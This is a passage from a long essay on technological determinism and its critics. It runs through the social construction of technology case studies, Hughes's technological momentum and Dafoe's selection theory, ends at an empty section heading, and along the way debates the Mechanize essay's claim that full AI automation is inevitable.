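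His example is the statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he writes, and he objects that treating a machine as the cause draws attention away from the people responsible.

Rewriting the statement with people as its subjects shows what he means. Planters bought the machines and stopped needing tenants to pick the cotton. The original statement had the order of events wrong as well as the cause. The federal government had been paying planters to grow less cotton since 1933, and many of them had already evicted tenants. Hundreds of thousands of black southerners had also moved north during the First World War, a generation before manufacturers mass-produced the picker.

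The Frailest Thing's *Leo Marx and Jacques Ellul on Technological Determinism* (2011) puts the two men at opposite poles of the debate. They are closer than that on language, since Ellul also said that technology acts only through people. But some of his claims become weaker when restated in terms of what people do. "Technology maps its own route" becomes "technicians fit new devices to existing ones", which is often true but leaves technicians, customers and ministers free to do something else.

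Winner's account of the reindeer herders already describes what the herders did, so it loses nothing when we translate it into claims about people. Leo Marx evidently saw no conflict between Winner's book and his own discussion of reification, the mistake of treating relations between people as a thing, because he refers readers to the book in a footnote to that discussion.

Marx raises a harder problem for anyone who says that technology shapes society. Automotive technology includes the engine, but presumably also the assembly lines, stockholders and dealers, and perhaps the roads and the oil industry. He says that estimating the impact of all this on society is a bit like estimating the impact of the bones on the body. Winner's large technical systems are just as inclusive, so although he can say that people inside them have lost control, he can't treat the systems as an outside cause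 of what happens to society.

### Hand-mills, carts and typewriters

Historians have objected that hard determinism is false, and one objection concerns Karl Marx's own example, the hand-mill. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they preferred central water-mills, where it was easier to make peasants pay.

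Inventions have also failed to change the societies that had them. Winner recounts that Hero of Alexandria developed a simple steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and the railway was used only to wheel a god on to the stage during plays. Effects attributed to a technology have also appeared without it. Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who complained that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, when Japan had women office workers with hardly any help from typewriters. Sociologists who study the social construction of technology have added many detailed cases.

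This evidence refutes the claim that a given technology determines the form of society. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that no one is in control, because differences between societies do not show that anyone chose them. French and English differ greatly, for example, though nobody designed either. To show control, a historian has to find people who wanted an outcome and were able to bring it about, such as the Justice Department officials who broke up AT&T.

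### Inevitability as an excuse

Critics also say that determinism is politically harmful. Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, complains that it "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use" (quoted on the website STS Infrastructures, 2019). Her paper *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) distinguishes several uses of it. Some scholars use it to describe history or as a method of research, but employers and officials use it to justify their decisions, for instance when a firm says that new machines leave it no choice but to cut jobs.

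Scientists have used this excuse too. In August 1945, a group of German physicists held by the British heard that Hiroshima had been bombed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, was so distressed that the others feared he would harm himself. Winner quotes Werner Heisenberg, who recalled arguing that Hahn bore no special responsibility because "the individual is replaceable". If Hahn had not discovered fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later.

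Heisenberg was probably right that the discovery would have come eventually, but its date can still matter enormously. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found fission in December 1938, and the Americans tested a bomb in July 1945. If fission had been discovered a few years later, there would very likely have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Hahn has a better excuse: he could not have known what others would do with his work.

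Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister from 1942 and another of Winner's examples, had no such excuse. In his final statement at Nuremberg in 1946, he described Hitler's regime as the first dictatorship to make full use of modern technology. He said that radio had subjected eighty million people to one man's will, and that telephones and teleprinters had carried orders directly to the lowest ranks, who obeyed them uncritically. He warned that technology could terrorise every country in the world. The New Atlantis recounts that he claimed full moral responsibility for the Nazi Party's actions but said he had known nothing of the extermination of the Jews. The court sentenced him to twenty years in prison and many of the other defendants to death.

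Besides blaming the machines, Speer presented his own conduct as one instance of a danger facing all modern countries, which could draw attention away from his requests for labour. The judges found that he had told Fritz Sauckel how many workers he needed, knowing that Sauckel would supply them by force. In a 1971 letter, made public in 2007, Speer admitted that he had been present in October 1943 when Heinrich Himmler announced that all the Jews would be killed.

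Speer's claim about telephones and dictators may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether he used forced labour. A person can lack control over a system and still be responsible for their own part in it. Winner's theory does not require a court to accept lack of control as an excuse.

A theory isn't false just because people misuse it, either. But a forecast that something is inevitable is unusual, because believing it can help make it come true. Suppose three companies would each hold back a dangerous product if the other two did. If each becomes convinced that its rivals will go ahead, all three will release the product, and the forecast will be correct only because they believed it.

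Belief in inevitability can also motivate people to act. Many Marxists thought revolution was inevitable and worked hard to bring it about. Such belief seems to discourage people who dislike the expected outcome and encourage those who want it.

### The claim that AI's future "is already written"

Some AI developers want the outcome they call inevitable. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, make all three determinist claims in *The future of AI is already written*. They write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, and that certain social structures must emerge at each stage. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They conclude that AI that fully replaces human workers is certain to come, and that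 the only real choice is whether to hasten it. Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, divides determinism into optimistic and critical forms. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil hold the optimistic form of a belief that Ellul held in despair.

The company has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion. The essay ends by asking readers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable" and saying that the company is hiring software engineers. The argument should still be answered on its merits.

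The first evidence for technological determinism is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases show that it rarely matters which inventor succeeds first. But these rivals knew much the same science and hoped to sell to similar customers, so the cases cannot show what a society with other aims would have invented.

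Barnett and colleagues also say that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. This rules out some histories but leaves many. Suppose one series of five inventions leads to the telescope, another series of five leads to the electric light, and neither series depends on the other. There are 252 ways to merge the two into a single sequence of ten while keeping each series in order. To narrow these to one history, Barnett and colleagues have to add that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, which is Ellul's automatism again.

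Their main evidence for this is that isolated civilizations converged on the same things, including writing, bureaucracy and the wheel. Three weeks later, Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* (2025) that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never built carts, although they had good roads. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but as Drago says, people can push a wheelbarrow. Drago also has an interest in the question, as co-founder of another start-up, Workshop Labs.

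The Mechanize essay's strongest claim is a narrower one, that nobody can permanently prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restricted nuclear power, but explain that coal, oil and gas could replace it, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons. They say human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits, so the fact that nobody has developed it is weak evidence against the claim.

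Drago calls this position unfalsifiable, because any technology that people give up is then classed as not decisive. The criticism is fair as long as a technology's advantages are judged after people have kept it or given it up. Someone could make the claim testable by listing the decisive technologies in advance.

His better reply is that people can create substitutes. He overstates renewable energy's share of all electricity as close to half, when it was about a third in 2024, but solar power supports his point. It was far too expensive to compete in 2000, when Germany began guaranteeing its producers a price for twenty years, and its cost fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Whether a country can do without coal therefore depends partly on what governments paid for decades earlier.

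Drago hopes that developers can do the same with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago expects people to pay for tools that keep them employed, but he concedes that they will have less buying power once they have lost their jobs.

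Even if full automation is certain, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. In *The inevitability fetish*, the Substack writer jodi7768 points out that people cannot stop death, but only a monster would conclude we should spread it as fast as possible. Barnett and his colleagues argue separately that automation is desirable, citing medical cures and material abundance, and their case for speed depends entirely on that argument.

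Other people in the industry accept the first determinist claim without the third. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a speech that the path to transformative AI "was laid out ahead of us". But in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he urged the public to make AI companies disclose more about what worries people.

Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, finds a larger gap in the Mechanize argument: it ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Unlike a stream, companies and governments can discuss which course to take. Barnett and his colleagues could reply that any nation that held back would fall behind the rest. That claim assumes continued rivalry, so it would no longer apply if the rivals made an agreement they could enforce.

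## The social construction of technology

Researchers in the social construction of technology (SCOT) programme hold that social groups determine what an artefact is, what form it takes and whether it works. They study one artefact at a time, such as a bicycle or a missile, and reconstruct what people disagreed about before its design settled. If they are right, people make choices at the points where Ellul thought measurement left them none.

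Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the programme in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. Trevor Pinch had studied solar physics and Wiebe Bijker the development of the bicycle, and they proposed to study technology with methods sociologists already used on science.

### How a SCOT study works

One of these methods came from the sociologist David Bloor, who wanted sociologists to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. In the early 1900s physicists believed in X-rays, which are real, and some also believed in N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and which do not exist. Bloor thought a sociologist should look for social causes of both beliefs, rather than attribute the first to evidence and the second to wishful thinking.

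Under this symmetry rule, a historian of technology may not say that one machine succeeded because it worked and another failed because it didn't. Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, explains that people reach agreement that a machine works only at the end of the process, so their agreement is something to explain.

A researcher starts by finding the relevant social groups, whose members attach the same meaning to the artefact. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. The researcher then looks for interpretive flexibility, meaning that the groups see the same object differently and so want different changes to it. Closure comes when the groups regard the main problems as solved and most of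 the rival designs disappear. Klein and Kleinman write in *The Social Construction of Technology* that SCOT assumes technical constraints always leave several possible designs, so the resulting design "could have been different".

### The bicycle

On a high-wheeler the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. A 1.2-metre wheel covered about 3.8 metres per turn, and a 1.5-metre wheel about 4.7. Makers therefore built the wheel as large as the rider's legs allowed. The rider sat almost directly above the axle, so a stone in the road could throw him over the handlebars.

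Young, athletic men liked this machine partly because its danger made riding it well a way to show off. Women in long skirts could hardly mount it, and many older men thought it was unsafe. One group saw a fall over the handlebars as evidence of the rider's courage, while another saw it as evidence of bad design. In his later book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), Bijker describes the high-wheeler as two artefacts, a "Macho Machine" that worked and an "Unsafe Machine" that did not.

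The groups' different problems led to different designs. Some makers built tricycles, while others moved the saddle back or made the front wheel smaller. The eventual solution was a chain, which let makers build a fast bicycle without a big wheel. If the chain turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a wheel only 0.75 metres across also covers 4.7 metres. John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885 had a chain and two wheels of similar size, and bicycles like it replaced the high-wheeler within about ten years.

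UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes, describes two ways groups can reach closure. One is rhetorical closure, in which makers simply announce that they have fixed the problem, for instance in advertisements about safety. The other is to redefine the problem, as with the air tyre.

John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, made an air tyre in 1888 for his son's tricycle. Small wheels shook their riders badly on rough roads, and he thought the tyre was the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it at first, because it looked ugly and engineers foresaw practical difficulties. Racing cyclists did not care about vibration, but after Willie Hume won races in Belfast on air tyres in May 1889, they soon wanted the tyres to solve a different problem, how to go faster.

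Pinch and Bijker's account of the bicycle may be too neat. In 2002 the cycling historian Nick Clayton complained that they had relied on poor secondary histories. Dunlop recalled that in his first experiment he rolled two wheels across a yard, and the one with an air tyre went much farther than the one with a solid tyre. If he remembered correctly, he knew from the start that the air tyre rolled easily. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether the idea that designs stabilise is adequate even for bicycles, which have since diversified again.

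The symmetry rule also leaves out the physical reasons a technology succeeds. Hume won because air tyres lost less energy on a rough surface, and if they had been slower, no change in how cyclists defined the problem would have helped. Cyclists chose the standard, and the properties of rubber and roads determined which tyre met it. Their choice still contradicts the second premise of Ellul's argument, that a comparison of methods leaves people nothing to choose, because measuring which tyre was faster could not settle whether speed mattered more than comfort.

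### Who should control the lathe?

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied the history of automatic machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. These tools seem much more similar than bicycles to the large technical systems that worried Winner.

After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools. In record-playback, which General Electric built in 1946 and 1947, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The tape then guided the machine as it made copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned an engineering drawing into numbers on a punched tape, and the machinist mainly loaded the metal and watched.

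Numerical control won with the backing of the US Air Force, which wanted complicated parts for fast aircraft and paid engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop the system. By Noble's count, the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The Air Force also bought machines for its contractors, so they didn't have to consider whether the machines were worth the price. American industry had just been through a wave of strikes, and Noble argues that managers also preferred the system because they hoped to take control of the pace of work away from unionised machinists.

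Numerical control let a programmer specify curved surfaces that no machinist could cut by hand. This technical advantage explains why the Air Force wanted it for aircraft wings, but not why record-playback received so little support for simpler parts. Numerical control also did not require managers to keep machinists away from the programs. When manufacturers began building small computers into machine tools in the 1970s, some German and Japanese firms let machinists write and correct programs on the shop floor.

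Noble's case contradicts the same premise of Ellul's as the air tyre does, but more was at stake because the choice affected who had authority at work. It also counts against Winner's claim that whoever is in control has to take roughly the same steps to maintain a technology, since a firm could keep its lathes running whether or not the machinists were in charge of the programs.

Winner nevertheless used Noble's research in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, his contribution to Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), as evidence that small details of design can settle political questions. He also described an older case, from the historian Robert Ozanne. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his company's Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, and at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned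 them after three years, but by then he had used them to destroy the moulders' union.

### Missile accuracy

Nuclear missiles are a harder case for SCOT, because their accuracy improved so steadily that it looked automatic. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. This radius fell from roughly two kilometres for the first Minuteman missiles in 1962 to about 100 metres for the MX in 1986. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked why this happened, drawing on interviews with the people who designed the guidance systems.

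Cities are so large that a missile does not need to be accurate to destroy one, but a missile silo is a small target with thick concrete walls. A common approximation of a warhead's power to destroy such a target is

*K* = *Y*^(2/3) / *C*²

where *Y* is the explosive yield and *C* is the circular error probable. Halving the error multiplies *K* by four. To get the same result with a bigger bomb, a country would have to multiply the yield by eight. So greater accuracy mattered most to people who wanted to attack silos, and even they had an alternative, which was to build bigger warheads. The Soviet Union relied on those for many years.

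Other customers for the same technology needed less accuracy. The US Navy meant its first submarine missile, Polaris, to threaten cities and did not try to make it accurate enough to destroy silos. Airlines began to use similar gyroscopes and accelerometers for navigation around 1970. Once the error was down to about one nautical mile per hour of flight, they asked for cheaper and more reliable equipment, and accuracy hardly improved. The comparison is imperfect, since pilots can correct small errors with radio beacons, but it shows that engineers did not keep making the instruments more accurate when nobody would pay for it.

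The Air Force and the engineers who supplied it prevailed. Accuracy gave the Air Force an argument for keeping missiles on land, because its missiles could do something the Navy's could not. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to build ever better gyroscopes and needed customers for them. MacKenzie thinks the trend toward greater accuracy was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each laboratory expected its rivals to improve and spent money to keep up, which produced the improvement they had all expected.

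This contradicts part of what Ellul called self-augmentation. Each new gyroscope built on an earlier one, but accuracy improved only while particular organisations kept paying for it, and progress stopped where they didn't. Ellul's claim that no one makes an overall decision holds up better, since MacKenzie found no one who had planned the whole thirty-year trend. The trend came out of rivalry and bargaining among the armed services, laboratories and politicians, which is close to what Winner meant by technological drift.

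### "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty"

Engineers call a device a black box when people can use it without knowing what is inside, and SCOT researchers promised to open the black boxes of technology. Winner replied in 1993 with "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He accepted that SCOT studies had shown "that choices are available", a phrase Aibar quotes from an earlier version of the paper, but he thought they offered little else.

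Critics complained that SCOT researchers explained where technologies came from but neglected their consequences, and that they counted only groups with a voice in the design. The air tyre illustrates both complaints. In the 1890s demand for tyres created a rubber boom. In the Congo, then the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, the king's agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers collect wild rubber. The villagers were not among the groups who argued about vibration and speed, so a history that ends when cyclists accept the tyre leaves them out.

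Winner also thought SCOT researchers looked only at the immediate interests of the people involved, and missed the deeper economic and cultural structures that keep some possibilities from ever being discussed. If everyone in an industry assumes managers should control production, historians will find no dispute about it to record. Finally, he accused the researchers of refusing to judge. They could describe how each group saw a technology without saying whether it was good, and he thought this tolerance amounted to moral and political indifference.

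Mark Elam answered Winner in 1994 with "Anti Anticonstructivism", a title that echoes the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's lecture "Anti Anti-Relativism". Geertz had argued that a person can reject the fears of relativism's critics without becoming a relativist. Aibar defends SCOT in a similar way, saying that its relativism is a method for explaining technical change, and that someone who refuses to explain a machine's success by its efficiency can still condemn the machine. This is a good answer to the charge that SCOT leads to indifference, though Aibar admits that its researchers had shown too little explicit concern with politics.

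Bijker answered the complaint about deeper structures with the idea of a technological frame, the shared goals, theories, tests and habits that guide how members of a group deal with an artefact. His main example is Bakelite, an early plastic. Chemists who worked on celluloid knew that phenol and formaldehyde reacted to form a hard mass, but they wanted a celluloid substitute that they could process with solvents in the usual way. Leo Baekeland, who came from outside the celluloid industry, learned to control the reaction with heat and pressure and patented the result. Aibar says these frames reveal exactly what Winner thought SCOT had missed, the "decisions never land[ing] on the agenda at all".

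Frames explain why experts overlook an option, but they are less helpful for understanding people who belong to no group that discusses the artefact. Aibar argues that weaker groups usually know their own interests quite well, and need practical resources more than moral advice from philosophers. This was not true of the Lapland herders when the first snowmobiles arrived, though it may be true of a trade union that opposes a new lathe.

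Klein and Kleinman also criticise SCOT for neglecting social structure and unequal power, so one can accept this part of Winner's complaint without sharing his politics. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* tries to combine the two approaches by connecting studies of particular designs and the controversies over them with a general criticism of technological civilisation.

### Robert Moses's low bridges

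Critics of Winner also attacked his best-known example of a political artefact. In the Daedalus essay he described about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, landscaped roads that lead from New York City towards the sea. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had supposedly ordered bridges too low for buses, which would make it hard for Black and poor New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, to reach Jones Beach, Moses's favourite park. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974).

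The German sociologist Bernward Joerges found that the evidence for Moses's motive was thin. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999), he traces it to two interviews that Caro conducted decades after the events, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and the other with a planner who had measured some of the bridges. Joerges also points out that Long Island had a railway and many ordinary roads. Higher bridges would not have let buses through, because park authorities across the United States, with apparently one exception, banned buses and lorries from parkways.

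Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, also sociologists, thought it was a mistake to look for the true version of the story. Joerges (1999) reports in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that they called it "a form of urban legend" that nobody could ever conclusively debunk. Joerges replied that urban legends have no known author, whereas this story came from Caro and Winner. He added that Moses's intentions were not his main concern. He doubted that any artefact has power because of its material form, and thought people should look instead at the words of those who speak for it.

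But some parts of the story are easy to check. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 structures on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. A bus was about twelve feet tall, and NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance of Moses's bridges as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four under eight feet.

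The measurements cannot show why the bridges were low. According to History News Network, the historian Kenneth Jackson told a journalist that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the design had attributed the height to cost. The bridges did not cut the beach off completely either. An article from the Manhattan Institute mentions a 1937 timetable with several daily buses to Jones Beach from Flushing, in Queens. However, Moses did stop a railway extension to the beach, and Shapiro gave Caro a plausible reason for building low bridges on a road where buses were already illegal, which was that a later government could easily repeal the ban but would find it hard to pull down bridges.

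It is therefore likely that Moses's bridges were unusually low and fairly likely that he wanted them to keep buses out, but doubtful that they had much effect on who went to the beach. Even if Caro was right about everything, the bridges would be a poor example of autonomous technology, because they would show an official using durable structures to impose his own purposes on other people.

### Technological momentum

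Shapiro's remark about bridges raises the question of what happens after closure, which SCOT researchers tended to neglect. Aibar writes that people can always reopen a black box "provided that enough work is done". That may take little work for a bicycle, but it can take an enormous amount for a city's roads. In the Daedalus essay, Winner, like Collingridge, said that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology.

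The American historian Thomas Hughes developed this into a theory of how technical systems change with age. He used the term technological momentum for the inertia a system gains as investment, skills and interests build up around it. He argued that society mostly shapes a system when it is young, but that the system does more to shape society as it matures. On this view, SCOT better explains a system's early years, and something closer to determinism its later ones.

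In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared how Chicago, Berlin and London adopted electricity. The three cities had access to much the same technology. In Chicago, Samuel Insull's company came to supply nearly the whole city from a few large power stations. London's local authorities guarded their independence, and around the First World War the city still had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies. Politics clearly affected how the systems developed in their early years.

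Hughes's main example of momentum is the German chemical company BASF. Before and during the First World War, it built large plants to make ammonia at high pressure and trained many engineers to run them. The war had created much of the demand, so when it ended, managers and engineers looked for other products that needed high pressure. In the 1920s they moved on to methanol and to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported fuel. In December 1933 IG Farben, the company that BASF had joined, accepted a guaranteed price for the petrol from Hitler's government, which wanted fuel that a blockade could not cut off. This looks much like the search for a new mission that Winner counted as reverse adaptation.

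Momentum differs from autonomy because it comes from people who have something to lose, and other people can overcome their resistance. In 1926 the British Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to connect the country's best power stations into a national grid. North-east England had one of the most advanced networks in the country, but it ran at 40 cycles per second while the new standard was 50. The system was mature and hard to change, but the government had it converted, which meant changing or replacing the motors of every customer who depended on the old frequency.

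The weakness of Hughes's theory is that historians usually judge a system's momentum by whether people managed to change it. To make predictions, they would have to estimate the momentum beforehand, for instance from the cost of replacing the equipment and the number of jobs at risk. The theory is still more useful than either extreme, because it replaces the question of whether people control technology with the question of how much it would cost them to change it at different times.

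### Does choice over designs mean control over the result?

SCOT researchers have shown that many designs could have been different. This does not by itself show that people control where technology is going. Suppose ten groups each choose between two designs for a different artefact. Together, their choices can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Every group may get the design it wants, although nobody has compared the combinations or chosen one of them.

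In the Daedalus essay, Winner describes an actual case of this kind, California's tomato harvest. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that could cut the plants, shake off the fruit and collect it in a single pass. Ordinary tomatoes could not survive this, so plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty ones. The machine lowered costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared.

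William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. A SCOT study could show that the engineers might have built a smaller, cheaper machine, and that the university listened to large growers more than to farm workers. All of this could be true even if no one decided that 3,400 growers should stop growing tomatoes. Winner's claim about drift concerns that overall outcome, so showing that each design was open to choice does not refute it.

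SCOT refutes Ellul's stronger claims. Technique cannot determine its own course if the Air Force can decide which kind of lathe to develop, or if airlines can stop paying for better gyroscopes. SCOT also makes it harder to argue that nobody *could* direct the overall result, because careful historians can identify the decisions behind it and who made them. But those people may have no reason to consider the combined effect of their decisions, and outsiders may discover the decisions too late.

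Lawyers for California farm workers did identify one such decision, the university's use of public money for research on farm machinery, and sued over it in 1979. In 1987 a trial court ordered the university to make sure its research took account of small farmers, but an appeal court overturned the order in 1989. By then machines had been harvesting nearly all of California's canning tomatoes for about twenty years.

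## Competition as the mechanism behind undirected technological change

The 3,400 Californians who gave up growing tomatoes probably did so mainly because of costs. Growers with the new harvester could sell more cheaply, and the canneries had no reason to pay extra for hand-picked tomatoes. The number of farms could therefore fall without anyone wanting it to. Neither Ellul nor Winner fully explained how technology can follow a course that nobody sets, but competition of this kind might explain it.

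### What it means to say that a system "needs" something

Someone could also explain large farms by saying that mechanised agriculture needed them. Winner often writes like this about power companies and space agencies, and Ellul about technique. Such explanations are called functional because they account for something by its useful consequences. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983), who examined economic and Marxist theories of technical change, objected to them.

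In the London Review of Books' *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, Elster says that functional explanation is not absurd in itself but needs a mechanism "by which the consequences feed back on their cause". In biology, for example, animals with hearts that pumped blood well left more offspring, so the usefulness of pumping helps explain why animals have hearts today. Elster complains that social scientists often notice that an institution benefits somebody and assume that the benefit explains the institution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, he accused Marxists of postulating "a purpose without a purposive actor".

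One claim he criticized was that capitalists keep some workers unemployed to hold down wages. Suppose an industry has 1,000 employers, and one of them could make an extra £10 a week by hiring another worker. The extra hire raises wages slightly, which costs the industry £50 a week, or 5p per employer. Together the employers lose £40 a week, but the one who hires gains £9.95 and so has a reason to hire. Unemployment may be in the interest of employers as a group, but that does not explain why any one of them would turn a worker away.

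The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that Marxists could supply the missing mechanism in two ways. People may see that an arrangement benefits them and deliberately keep it, or a process like Darwinian selection may remove arrangements that lack the benefit. Most of Winner's cases of reverse adaptation work through intention, since managers know their organisation needs a new mission and look for one. The only mechanism behind Ellul's claim that technique maps its own route is the habit of choosing whatever is most efficient, and efficiency often does not settle the choice.

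Elster drew the stronger conclusion that social explanations must ultimately refer to the actions of individuals. A reader can reject this and still ask for the mechanism, as Levine, Sober and Wright recommend in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*. Criminologists may reasonably attribute a fall in crime to there being fewer young men, without knowing what individual offenders were thinking and without claiming that crime fell because society needed it to.

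Competition is only one possible mechanism. The economist Friedrich Hayek described how people make a path through a wood. Each walker takes the easiest way and tramples the undergrowth a little, which makes the same way easier for the next. Nobody plans the path or competes over it. The five towns whose bus connections formed a ring were not rivals either. Competition is more important for the largest technical systems because it can also explain why people go along with a direction of change they dislike.

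### Dafoe's theory

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. States and firms can choose any technologies and institutions, but those that choose less competitive ones lose wars or customers unless they copy their rivals. The more competitive technologies and institutions therefore become common, regardless of what most people would have preferred. People make the decisions at every step, as when a general orders new rifles after a defeat, so the theory avoids Leo Marx's objection to treating technology as something that acts.

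Dafoe thought this mechanism could reconcile determinists with researchers who study the social construction of technology, because each side may be right at a different scale. A historian studying the design of a tyre or lathe finds people who could have chosen differently, while someone who compares whole continents over centuries may find them converging. Electricity shows both patterns. Countries use about fifteen types of plug, because an army or an exporter gains very little from the shape of the pins. But almost every government that could afford electricity has built a supply, since a country without one could hardly run a modern factory.

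Scale matters here mainly because longer periods and larger areas include more rivals and give them more time to overtake one another. Competition can still force a small decision, as when a shop in a price war has to match the prices of the shop opposite. Large differences, such as which side of the road countries drive on, can last for centuries if they put nobody at much of a disadvantage.

Distance also lets societies keep different technologies. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, collects surprising cases in which premodern societies took different technological paths, and argues that more paths are possible than people assume. These cases are evidence against the idea that technology has only one path, but they are weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because many premodern societies were too far apart to compete. For example, the Mesoamericans who had wheeled toys but no carts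 did not face an army with wagons until the Spanish arrived.

Dafoe presents his military-economic theory as a special case of a more general one, sociotechnical selectionism, which also covers social construction. For example, racing cyclists who prefer the faster tyre are also selecting designs, but by a standard they chose themselves. Seen this way, the two schools disagree about who or what does the selecting. The general theory is so broad, however, that hardly any history could contradict it. The military-economic theory is easier to contradict because it predicts that countries under heavy pressure will become alike in the things that help them win.

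Dafoe also thought that scholars had been too quick to dismiss determinism. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" in three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and reviewed the top 20 references from each. He concluded that writers mainly use the term to criticise other people's claims. The sample comes from the field in which social construction developed, so it may overstate how hostile other fields are to determinism. But McCarthy (2013), in *Technology and 'the international'*, says that scholars of international relations also ritually disclaim determinism, and warns them against dismissing technology's influence altogether.

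### How shares can change when nobody's aims do

A simple calculation shows how selection can work without any copying. Suppose some organisations put growth first and grow by 5 per cent a year. Others also care about shorter hours or cleaner rivers, and grow by 2 per cent. The first kind begins with 1 per cent of total output. Its share after *t* years is

0.01 × 1.05ᵗ / (0.01 × 1.05ᵗ + 0.99 × 1.02ᵗ)

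This comes to about 15 per cent after 100 years and 77 per cent after 200. Meanwhile, the economy's growth rate rises from about 2 per cent to 4.3 per cent. Every organisation has kept the aims it started with, but an economist who saw only the totals might conclude that people had come to value growth more.

After 200 years the slower organisations produce about 52 times as much as they did at the start. Their smaller share harms them only if the faster organisations can use their greater size against them, for instance by outbidding them for land or paying more lobbyists. The danger is greater between states, because a neighbour with a much larger economy can afford a much larger army.

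The calculation is artificial because it assumes that growth rates stay the same for two centuries, which few firms have managed. Copying can produce the same result much sooner. If organisations representing 1 per cent of the slower group's output switch to putting growth first each year, the growth-first share after 100 years is about 93 per cent, instead of 15 per cent without copying. Some people in this case have changed their aims, but in response to what others were doing, as the later buyers of snowmobiles did.

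Suppose that a government taxes the growth-first organisations by about 2.9 per cent of their output each year and spends the money in a way that favours neither group. This reduces their growth to 2 per cent and removes their advantage. If the tax begins in the first year, their share stays at 1 per cent, but if it begins after 100 years, their share stays at the 15 per cent it has reached by then.

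The levy must also apply to everyone. Suppose one country refuses to collect it, and that country has a tenth of the growth-first organisations, which together account for 0.1 per cent of world output.

| Years | All growth-first organisations, no levy | All growth-first organisations, levy everywhere | Organisations outside the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 15% | 1% | 2% |
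| 200 | 77% | 1% | 25% |
| 300 | 98% | 1% | 86% |

A levy that covers nine-tenths of the organisations delays the outcome by about 80 years but does not prevent it. The delay would be shorter if organisations could move abroad to avoid the levy. Even so, 80 years would give the governments that collect the levy a long time to persuade or pressure the one that does not.

### Two centuries of rivalry between states

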